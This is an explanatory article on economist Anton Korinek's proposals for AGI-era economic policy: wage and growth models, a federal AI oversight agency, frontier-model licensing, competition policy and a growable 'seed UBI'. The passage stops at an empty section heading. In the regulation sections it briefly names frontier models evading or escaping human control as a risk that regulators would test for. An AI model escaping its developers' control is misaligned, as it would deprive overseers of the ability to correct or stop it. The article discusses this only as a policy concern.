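# Anton Korinek's policy proposals for artificial general intelligence and economic disruption

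## The economic case for preparing for AGI

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how advanced artificial intelligence would affect wages, growth and public finances. He argues that governments should prepare now for AI able to do most human work, even though nobody knows when it will arrive. He has proposed a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, income payments that grow if wages fall, and a tax system that depends less on labor. These proposals rest on the economic claim that machines able to replace workers in every task could make a country much richer while reducing the value of its workers' labor.

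Korinek spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015 (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He arrived at Virginia in 2018, took his first post at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, in 2020, and began his first fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2021 (Korinek 2024, curriculum vitae). In 2025 he joined the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) disclosed that the seat was unpaid and that Anthropic had no say in their analysis. Later in 2026 Anthropic hired him, on leave from Virginia, to lead research on how AI could reshape economic activity. In *Transformative AI*, a Bank of England keynote that June, Korinek (2026) said that his views rested on research done at Virginia and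 did not necessarily represent Anthropic's. Anthropic still has a commercial stake in the taxes and rules he writes about, though most of his proposals predate the job.

Korinek's fullest statement of his argument, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform intellectual tasks at or above human level across domains. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, uses a wider term, transformative AI, for machines, including robots, that can do virtually all economically valuable work. Both kinds of AI threaten the labor share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

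### Three production functions

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs. Korinek uses three, one for each economic age. In each, Y is total output, A is the level of technology, and F is the rule that turns quantities of inputs into output. The ages differ in which inputs they use and in which of those inputs people can make more of.

Korinek models output in the Malthusian age, before the Industrial Revolution, as Y = A F(T, L), where T is land and L is human labor. Technology barely advanced and land was fixed, so each additional worker added less to the harvest than the one before. Population grew until the last worker produced just enough to survive, so land was the valuable input and additional labor was worth almost nothing.

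In the industrial age, capital replaced land in the production function Y = A F(K, L), where K is machinery, buildings and equipment. Capital can accumulate faster than human populations can grow, so labor became the bottleneck. Output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages rose in parallel.

Under AGI the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where K is still traditional capital and M is computing power and robots that can do human work. Because M is added to L, a unit of M is a perfect substitute for a unit of L, so no employer has a reason to pay a worker more than the equivalent machine costs.

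In an invented example, F is the square root of the product of its two inputs, A is 1, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital, 100 workers and no machines. Output is 100. If each worker earns what the last worker adds to output, the wage is 0.5 and the labor share is one half. Adding 300 units of machines doubles output to 200, the square root of 100 × 400, but halves the wage to 0.25 and reduces the labor share to one eighth.

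The example also shows that the simple model does not guarantee a falling wage. If traditional capital also grows fourfold, to 400, output reaches 400 and the wage returns to 0.5, although the labor share stays at one eighth. A falling labor share therefore follows almost directly from the plus sign, while a falling wage requires machines to multiply faster than whatever they work with. Better technology, a higher A, would also raise wages. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that full automation of production reliably raises growth and lowers the labor share, but that wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. Korinek's unqualified statement in 2024 that wages will diminish is stronger than his later survey supports.

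Output rises even in the scenario that is bad for wages, which is important for policy. Korinek concludes that a small share of the extra output would be enough to compensate the workers who lose, leaving nobody worse off. Markets would not make that transfer on their own, and existing social insurance mostly depends on current or past employment. His argument assumes that AGI arrives and that capable robots soon follow, though he thinks the challenges remain "directionally correct" if AGI does not arrive.

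### Four scenarios for wages

The three formulas compare whole eras and leave out the transition between them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model that transition year by year. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to do each task. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so plentiful output from machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, up to a point.

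Labor stays scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor. The simulations begin with about 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, which puts the threshold at about 82%. Once automation crosses the threshold, displaced workers crowd into tasks that machines also do, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. Investment raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, which they simulate under four sets of assumptions.

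| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Task complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in step |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
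| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays out of reach | Wages collapse early, then recover from around year 9 as capital catches up |

With the published parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5, in the AGI scenarios. It then stays flat while output compounds.

These figures are model outputs under chosen parameters, not forecasts. The 18%, for example, equals a productivity parameter of 0.5, minus a discount rate of 0.04 and a depreciation rate of 0.10, all divided by a risk-aversion parameter of 2. With productivity at 0.3, the same formula gives 8%. Extensions to the model can also raise or lower the results. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as minerals that earns a tenth of total income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce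 after 25. When they let machines do research as well, the returns to all inputs rise, including wages. The scenarios are more useful for showing which facts matter, chiefly whether machines remain unable to do some human tasks and how fast investment responds.

### Comparative advantage and the work that remains

Some economists think the worry about wages is misplaced. Korinek cites the economics writer Noah Smith for the argument that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even a machine that is better at every task has limited time, so its owner gains most by using it where its advantage over people is largest and leaving the rest to them.

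Korinek accepts that trade between people and machines would continue to benefit both, but replies that the terms of trade could worsen for people, meaning that an hour of human work would buy less machine output. Suppose an AI system does in one minute what a person does in an hour. If the system's time sells for $600 an hour, the person can find work only at less than $10 an hour. If the price falls to $60 an hour, that limit falls to $1. Comparative advantage holds in both cases. Korinek's own analogy is that horses and people still have comparative advantages relative to each other, as they always have, yet the combustion engine greatly reduced what a horse is worth.

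The two sides disagree about how much computing will cost in the future. If chips or electricity remain scarce, or demand for computing keeps outgrowing supply, Smith is more likely to be right. Korinek treats computing as something the economy can produce more of, and he expects the computing power of a chip that cost about $60,000 in 2024 to become much cheaper within a few years. He also warns that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages, which would make a low wage ceiling harder to live with. One weakness of the horse comparison is that people, unlike horses, can own shares or receive public payments, so their incomes can rise while their wages fall.

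Korinek expects some human work to survive AGI, though part of it would last only for a time. Companies need years to build and install machines, and the machines need practice to pick up knowledge that nobody has written down. Many customers will distrust them at first, and doctors or lawyers may end up as a "human veneer" on AI-generated advice. The law also reserves some roles, such as judge and company officer, for natural persons, until legislatures decide otherwise.

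Korinek also gives more durable reasons why some jobs may stay human. People may want a therapist or childcare worker who really shares their feelings, and they may care that an athlete or dancer is human. Many religions require a person to perform their rites. Someone also has to decide what counts as AI behavior in line with human values, which depends more on human preferences than on intelligence. Korinek expects even these niches to shrink, because customers would give up more and more quality by insisting on a person, but this is a prediction about taste that the economics does not settle. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible if society chooses to keep enough jobs human.

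### How soon

The dates in the two AGI scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who guessed in May 2023, "without much confidence," that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. When Korinek turned to the subject in 2015, he thought AI would become very powerful within a couple of decades. He later told the Richmond Fed that it had taken one decade.

His more recent work on speed concerns AI that improves AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, models an economy in which progress in one research field raises productivity in others. Growth speeds up through two feedback loops, because better technology accelerates further research and higher output funds more of it. It slows down as new ideas get harder to find. If the feedback loops are stronger than this slowdown,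 growth accelerates without limit, which economists call explosive growth. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where output in the model becomes infinite.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a general audience by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks if automation spreads evenly across sectors. Automating a task in computer hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. The 13% figure rests on the convenient assumption that the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck for the rest. The 2024 scenarios were built on the opposite assumption, that tasks are strong complements. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important, but argue that fast enough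 automation of new tasks can offset them. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode, and they call their result "a statement about possibility." Korinek was less guarded when he told Cole in September 2026 that the explosion could come "within as little as three years," half the six years given in the paper's abstract.

Other forecasts from 2026 cover an earlier step, the automation of AI research itself. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that an AI model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for models less capable than the most advanced ones. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and leads the institute where Korinek works, so his view and Korinek's are not independent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published in September, describes AI as on track to automate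 most AI research and development within a few years. Data from the wider economy do not yet confirm these forecasts. Korinek told Cole that AI is still invisible in the macroeconomic numbers, even as investment in it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

### Eight policy challenges

Korinek's case for starting early is that institutions change slowly and AI may not. In the 2024 paper he lists eight problems that AGI would create for economic policy:

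1. Income would concentrate among the owners of capital, and more severely between countries than within them.
2. Schools and universities would be teaching skills that employers no longer pay for.
3. Mass job loss could cause unrest and weaken democracies.
4. Central banks and treasuries would lose familiar guides, such as the link between unemployment and inflation, along with much of the revenue from taxes on wages.
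5. A few AI companies could come to dominate many markets.
6. Patent and copyright law would have to deal with inventions and works that AI produces in bulk.
7. Much faster growth could bring much higher energy use and pollution.
8. Countries would need to share the costs of AI safety and manage shifts in power between them.

Korinek's proposals are much more developed in some areas than in others. To support incomes, he has proposed a universal payment that starts very small and can expand, and he favors broader ownership of capital. On public revenue, he and the economist Lee Lockwood have worked out a sequence of tax reforms. He and Joseph Stiglitz have studied steering, the use of taxes, subsidies or rules to influence which technologies companies develop. He has proposed a federal agency, the AI Control Council, to address safety and oversight, and has written separately on concentration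 in the AI market. His work on monetary policy is at an earlier stage. In the June 2026 keynote, he cited unfinished notes and suggested that government spending and taxes are better suited than interest rates to dealing with a slump that starts with displaced workers. He treats political stability mainly as a reason to act on incomes.

Korinek mostly raises questions about education, intellectual property and the environment. He recommends teaching people to work with AI, to take on roles where a human presence matters and to be informed citizens, but he names no program or budget. He asks who should own what AI creates and how long protection should last, but gives no answer. He weighs pollution against the hope that AI will speed up clean energy, but offers no measure of his own. The 2026 keynote covers incomes, taxes, steering and monetary policy, but not these three topics.

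## A federal agency to oversee advanced AI

Korinek proposed the AI Control Council in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. His article for the Brookings Institution, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, deals with the harm AI systems can do in operation, not with their effect on wages. Most of its evidence comes from the Facebook Files, a *Wall Street Journal* series that drew on disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen.

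### Direct and social control

Korinek starts from a principle of control theory, the engineering of steering systems toward desired outcomes. A system that optimizes a single objective sacrifices the other things its designers care about whenever they conflict with that objective. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter did too. Such conflicts are common on social networks. Facebook's recommendation model predicts which posts a user is most likely to engage with. If an outrageous falsehood draws more clicks than an accurate report, ranking by clicks pushes the accurate report down the page, and a model that predicts clicks better does this more reliably.

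Korinek uses "direct control" to mean that an AI system does what its operator wants. In his Facebook example, Mark Zuckerberg launched a campaign in March 2021 to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but the platform became a source of rampant misinformation instead. Korinek regards direct control as a technical problem. With enough effort, engineers can explain a single decision of a large neural network, but they cannot foresee all the decisions it will make.

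Social control means that the system also serves society's objectives. Korinek's example is Instagram, which Facebook owns. According to Haugen, the company knew from its own research that Instagram use was associated with serious increases in body-image problems among teenage girls, and it did not adequately respond. Better engineering alone would not have helped, because the model was working as intended and the harm fell on people outside the company. The vaccine case is less clear-cut than Korinek suggests, because the system that spread the misinformation was still optimizing for the engagement target Facebook had set.

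Korinek argues that existing regulation has gaps and acts mostly after harm has occurred. For example, no agency covered the effect of recommendation models on mental health. Amazon used a résumé-screening system that was biased against women, and Microsoft ran a chatbot that posted offensive tweets. Both problems came to light only afterward. Later correction cannot undo some harms, such as deaths in a riot that a social network helped to incite.

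He adds that the United States has often created expert agencies for hazardous new technologies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These precedents support the case for expert agencies better than the case for creating them early. The FAA was established in 1958 and the nuclear commission in 1975, decades after the first airliners and reactors, although earlier bodies had done part of their work.

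### What the Council would do

Korinek gives the Council five functions:

1. It would fund research on direct control. Private companies have most of the computing power and talent, but too little incentive to pay for research that benefits everyone.
2. It would decide which AI systems fall under its oversight, using criteria such as the size of the neural network, the computing power employed, and the system's reach, meaning how many people it affects and how widely.
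3. It would require impact assessments and run its own audits and experiments. A social network might have to report on its users' mental health, and the developer of a biology tool on whether someone could use it to create new pathogens.
4. It would order remedies when an assessment revealed risks or abuses, and enforce them.
5. It would publish the lessons, so that other developers could avoid the same mistakes and consumers, workers and investors could choose which companies to support.

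Existing agencies would keep their jurisdiction. If a self-driving car crashed, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would stay in charge and the Council would lend its expertise. The effect of social networks on teenagers' mental health is a new domain, so the Council could intervene itself. In Korinek's third example, a social network shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to lower their mood and thereby depress the market for its own profit. If the rules on market manipulation did not cover this, the Council would investigate alongside the Securities and Exchange Commission.

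In a hypothetical case, Google submits Gemini 4, its leading general-purpose model at the end of 2026. The model would probably qualify on computing power or reach alone. Because it can write persuasive text and answer questions about biology, the Council asks for assessments of manipulation, misinformation and pathogen risks. The Council's auditors give laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and find that the model makes a dangerous procedure much easier. The Council orders Google to limit that kind of help to vetted researchers, confirms that Google has complied, and publishes its findings, presumably without the details that would help an attacker.

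Korinek's proposal would leave Congress to write nearly all of the statute, including several provisions that would decide this case. It sets no threshold for computing power or reach, and it does not define how much added risk justifies an order. It also does not specify whether Google could sell the model during the assessment, an important omission in a plan meant to prevent harm. Nor does it specify the Council's budget, who would appoint its members, or what penalties and appeals would apply.

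### Licensing and the burden of proof

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), answered some of these questions. Korinek helped set the direction of the paper, which had 24 authors, though not every author endorsed every claim. Its scope is narrower than the Council's would have been and excludes issues such as Instagram's effect on teenagers. It addresses "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control.

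The white paper recommends that experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives develop safety standards together. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities, give outside examiners access, and use the results to decide whether and how to release a model. They would run a lighter assessment regularly afterward, perhaps every three months. Companies would report to regulators on what they are building, and whistleblower protection would help keep the reports honest. A supervisory authority could fine companies or bar them from the market.

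Anderljung and colleagues reserve licensing for the highest-risk models, where other approaches look inadequate. A license to deploy a model would work much like new drug approval. They also consider licenses to develop a model, because it could be stolen or its developer could use it internally before any public release. They take no position on which agency should do all this.

The agency could cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations. Developers can calculate this figure in advance, but it says less about a model's capabilities as algorithms improve. Korinek cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about 6.4 × 10^24 operations, one sixteenth of the threshold. The white paper therefore suggests lowering the threshold over time.

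Anderljung and Korinek (2024) made a more definite proposal in a January article for the legal publication Lawfare, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called for a new federal body, possibly inside the Department of Commerce. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it was unclear what the government could do if Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model. The government might have used the president's emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair practices or the Energy Department's controls on weapons-related capabilities, but Congress had not designed any of them for this purpose.

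For the riskiest systems, they suggested a "safety case," in which the company must show a regulator that the risk is acceptable. They rejected making the regulator prove a model unsafe, because the stakes are high and companies know far more about their models than regulators do. This partly settles whether approval should come before release, at least for the most dangerous models. Who would run the new body, what it would cost and how much risk is acceptable remained open.

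### Competition and international cooperation

Safety rules may also shape the market. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several, because training is expensive and each additional use costs little. If a model cost $1 billion to train and one cent per query to run, a company that answered 1 billion queries would pay $1.01 for each, and a company that answered 100 billion would pay two cents. The three leaders they named in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, still make the strongest public models at the end of 2026, which fits their prediction of a small group better than that of a single winner.

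They recommend keeping the market open to newcomers, mainly by policing mergers, exclusive deals with cloud providers and prices set low to drive out rivals. If a few companies dominate anyway, regulators should treat them somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality, safety and equal access. Breaking companies up, as the government did with AT&T, is a last resort.

Competition policy and safety policy can conflict. Fierce competition tempts companies to skimp on safety research, and a few developers are easier to monitor than many. But a company with monopoly profits can build more powerful models sooner and lobby harder against regulation. In a follow-up paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra examine how one company could come to dominate the market. One route is a feedback loop in which the lab with the best model uses it to build the next one faster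 than its rivals can. They accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to give up some competition for safety.

Korinek treats AI safety as a global public good. All of humanity would benefit from safe AGI, but a few companies and countries would bear the cost, so each has a reason to spend too little and rely on the others. He calls for international standards, specialized institutions, ways to verify compliance, and joint funding of safety research. These proposals extend his 2021 argument for public research funding to the international level, but he does not say who should pay how much or what would happen to a country that refused.

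### Rival designs and objections

The main alternative is to rely on existing agencies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, defended this approach at Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* webinar, which Korinek moderated in September 2023. Thierer counted 434 federal agencies with 2.2 million employees, and pointed to the Food and Drug Administration's work on medical devices and the highway agency's on driverless cars. He wanted regulators to judge what AI does in each setting and leave its design to companies. He also doubted that other countries would honor an agreement on AI, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it.

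Korinek thinks existing agencies should oversee AI in their own fields and a new agency should cover what falls between them, an approach built into the Council. The case for this approach depends on where the worst harms arise. Car crashes and faulty medical devices already have regulators, but a general-purpose model that evades human control belongs to no sector. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author of the 2023 white paper, took a middle position at the webinar, proposing that the largest models be listed in a national register that could grow into an agency. Representative Ted Lieu was undecided between one agency and several, but he preferred regulators to detailed statutes because regulators can correct a mistake without an act of Congress.

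A separate Brookings commentary, *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, proposes a broader agency for consumer-facing digital services, covering both platforms such as Instagram and AI such as chatbots. The agency would identify a risk, convene industry experts to help draft a code of conduct, and punish violations. Unlike Vipra and Korinek, the commentary rejects utility-style regulation as too rigid for AI.

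Letting industry help make the rules risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Korinek did not discuss this danger in 2021. Anderljung and colleagues do, and they suggest independent expertise, broad participation in rulemaking, rotation of staff, and waiting periods before regulators can take industry jobs. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies their proposed rules would cover, which shows how hard it is to find expertise outside the industry. They leave open how to stop a government from abusing its power over AI.

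Recruiting experts is a related difficulty, because an agency that knows less than the AI companies has to rely on what they tell it. Korinek answered in 2021 that leading researchers understand the stakes and would be eager to serve if the Council could make real progress. That prospect may attract some people, but he proposed no pay scale or hiring rules to help the Council compete with AI companies.

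Korinek responded to the charge that regulation slows innovation by saying that the Council's research would help every developer, that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that common standards keep companies from cutting corners to get ahead. Anderljung and Korinek add that the burden would fall on the few companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. They concede that this could concentrate the market further, and propose antitrust enforcement and public support for smaller developers. Korinek also warned at the webinar that regulation could weaken the country's competitive position, a risk these remedies do not address.

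### The law in December 2026

The United States has no agency with the Council's powers. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026.

Anthropic, where Korinek now works, has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. The draft represents the company's position, not Korinek's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model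 escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine models and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would register with the department but would not need a license. The company being evaluated could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

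Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. This is plausible if the draft prevents the use of the improvised powers that Anderljung and Korinek listed. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

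The draft differs most from Korinek's published proposals on the burden of proof, because it would require government lawyers to show that a model is dangerous. He and Anderljung rejected that arrangement in 2024. The Council would also have chosen which systems to examine, run its own audits, and acted on risks far smaller than a billion-dollar disaster.

The European Commission's powers are closer to the Council's. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing such models, whereas a safety-case regime would require it for the riskiest ones.

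## Income support if wages fall

Korinek put his plan for supporting incomes to the U.S. Senate in November 2023, in a written statement for a forum on AI and the workforce. Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, asked senators to prepare for three scenarios instead of betting on one:

- In the historical scenario, AI resembles steam power or electricity. It automates some tasks, creates others and makes workers more productive.
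- In the baseline scenario, AI matches people at all work tasks in 20 years.
- In the aggressive scenario, machines can do all cognitive work within 5 years, or by late 2028. Office jobs disappear faster than manual ones, because robots still have to catch up.

Korinek gave each of the three scenarios a probability of at least 10%, which leaves 70% unassigned, and said he was highly uncertain. A 10% chance of AGI within five years is enough to justify some preparation, but a huge new program is hard to defend when AI is at least that likely to turn out to be an ordinary technology. He therefore looked for policies that would make sense in all three scenarios.

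### The seed UBI

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Korinek opposes a large UBI under present conditions because existing programs direct money to people in need at a lower cost. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Juelfs estimated that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue. But if AGI took away most people's wages, nearly everyone would need support, and targeting would lose much of its advantage.

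Korinek proposes a "seed UBI," a token payment that starts now and grows automatically if one of the AGI scenarios arrives. The early payments would add little to anyone's budget, but they are meant to get the government to build a register of eligible people, a way to reach all of them and a rule for adjusting the amount. Korinek argues that building this system takes too long to wait for a crisis, and that it could also deliver money after a natural disaster or a financial crash. If AGI never came, the country would have spent a little on small payments and administration. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise conclude that policies that work across different scenarios would be especially valuable.

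The Senate statement gives no amount or formula for the payment. Korinek and Juelfs had suggested indexing it to the growth of non-labor income, the part of national income that does not go to workers. This income would rise both because AI enlarged the economy and because workers' share of national income fell.

If a formula indexes a small payment to non-labor income, the payment can stay small even when that income grows quickly. In an invented example, national income is $100,000 per adult and the labor share is 60%, so non-labor income is $40,000 per adult. The government pays every adult $10 a month. AI then raises national income to $132,000 per adult and cuts the labor share to 45%, close to the extreme case that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Non-labor income rises by about 82%, to $72,600 per adult, but the indexed payment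 rises only to about $18 a month.

Indexing alone would therefore keep a token payment small. To replace lost wages, the payment would have to start larger or grow much faster than non-labor income. For example, a "shift rule" (also invented) could pay out half of the income that has moved from labor to capital since the labor share was 60%, with a minimum of $10 a month.

| Invented case | Income per adult | Labor share | Indexed payment per month | Shift-rule payment per month |
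|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | 60% | $10 | $10 |
| AI boom | $132,000 | 45% | $18 | $825 |
| Decline unrelated to AI | $100,000 | 56% | $11 | $167 |

The shift rule would provide substantial support in the AI boom, at a cost of 7.5% of national income. But it would also pay $167 a month if the labor share fell four percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. The U.S. labor share fell slightly more than that in the four decades after 1980. The rule could also fail in an ordinary recession, when profits often fall faster than wages, so the labor share rises just as people lose their jobs. Business owners can sometimes choose whether to take their income as salary or profit, which makes the labor share a less reliable measure. Above all, a national average does not show who has lost income.

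Korinek wanted the government to work through such choices in advance, and he made two recommendations. The first was a commission of AI experts and economists with four tasks:

1. Assess how different AI scenarios would affect workers and the distribution of income.
2. Test how well the existing safety net would protect workers in each scenario.
3. Propose reforms to the tax code and to programs such as unemployment insurance, Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance.
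4. Work out how to raise enough revenue if labor's role declined.

Second, he recommended that Congress instruct the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to write an operational plan within 12 months. It would define who was eligible, how payments would reach them, where the money would come from, and how benefits would adjust to economic conditions, productivity growth and the pace of automation. It would also list the laws and regulations that needed changing.

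### Income or capital

Korinek's statement also mentions universal basic capital (UBC), which gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, such as shares in AI companies. Ownership is very uneven today. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2019 survey in which 47% of American families had no exposure to the stock market, and they put the median family's net worth at about two years of income.

If AI moves income from wages to profits, the dividends people receive under universal basic capital (UBC) rise without a new vote in Congress. A universal basic income (UBI) needs a formula to adjust in the same way. Korinek and Juelfs discuss a version of UBC proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which large companies would give shares to a public fund that paid everyone an annual dividend. They like it because it would spread the risks of new technology widely.

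Providing an income through capital takes a lot of capital. At a return of 8.3%, the 2030 figure in the extreme scenario, a $10,000 stake yields $830 a year, so an income of $12,000 a year would take about $145,000 per person. Dividends can also collapse in a bad year, and people who are free to sell their shares may do so when short of money. A UBI can reach a newly unemployed worker the next month, but it depends on continued political support. The two can be combined, with a UBI providing income during the decades it takes to build up enough capital.

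### When payments should depend on work

Many basic-income proposals would require recipients to work or to contribute to society in some other way. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that such conditions make sense only if people left to themselves would work too little. This can happen when work benefits others, for example through social ties or political stability, or when people underestimate how much it benefits them. In simplified notation, the ideal subsidy for an hour of work is

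s = (E + B − P) / U

where E is the benefit to other people, B is the benefit the worker really gets apart from wages, P is the benefit the worker expects, and U is the value of an extra dollar to the worker, which converts the result into money. With invented values of $2 for E, $5 for B and $3 for P, all already in dollars, the subsidy is $4 an hour. If work does nothing for others and people judge its benefits correctly, the subsidy is zero. It can even be negative, as when commuters slow one another down.

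Even if work has these hidden benefits, Korinek and Juelfs would prefer to provide them in other ways. They point out that losing a job tends to harm people's health and their families, whereas retirement on average makes people happier. They infer that the social meaning of not working matters, and that society could learn to see the end of work as a well-earned retirement. The comparison is weaker for young people who have never found a job, because they have no career to look back on.

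In Korinek and Juelfs's model, the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least should stop working first, whereas a welfare system with work requirements makes low earners work. Unconditional payments also help those who keep working, because if some people use the money to work less, employers have to offer the rest higher wages or better conditions. People who love their jobs could continue, even at very low pay, and Korinek and Juelfs accept that governments may need to support jobs for those who want them during the transition.

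### How much redistribution

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, makes it possible to estimate the size of the transfers. Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others, such as construction and electrical work. In their model, AI does not directly affect the second group. They assign no probabilities to their three scenarios. The table compares each scenario with an economy without AI.

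| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labor receives 45.2% of an economy 1.324 times as large as it would have been without AI. That equals about 60% of GDP without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) stresses that a falling labor share does not have to mean falling labor income. He extended the model to ten years and found that only the modest scenario required any net transfer to labor as a whole.

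Some workers lose a lot of income even though the economy gains overall. Cognitive occupations as a group earn 31% less than they would have without AI, because wages are lower and more than a fifth of the jobs have gone. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring this income would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy's gain is almost three times the loss, so the money would exist, but they see no precedent for transfers that large in response to technological change.

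Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic, because over ten years accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead, so fewer workers will have to switch careers. Governments could also help workers by taxing consumption more and wages less. He adds that U.S. unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slaveowners about 5% of GDP after abolition. These precedents support his case only in part, because the first was temporary, the second was a one-time settlement, and both were well short of 9% every year.

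The reassuring total also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario shrinks to 21.3% and the labor share falls to 41.2%, which leaves total labor income about 17% below its path without AI. Compensating workers is hardest when AI replaces many people but improves productivity only a little. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2%, and protecting the income of cognitive occupations would use up 84% of the gain.

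The model probably understates some losses even within the cognitive group. In the model, a laid-off programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, but studies find that displaced workers earn 10% to 20% less in their next job.

The results could also change after 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop at that year largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In the model, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because people still do the physical jobs. If robots took over those jobs too, the gains could disappear, as in the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh simulated in 2024. Tabarrok's ten-year version uses the same code, so it does not test that possibility.

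### Slumps, democracy and other countries

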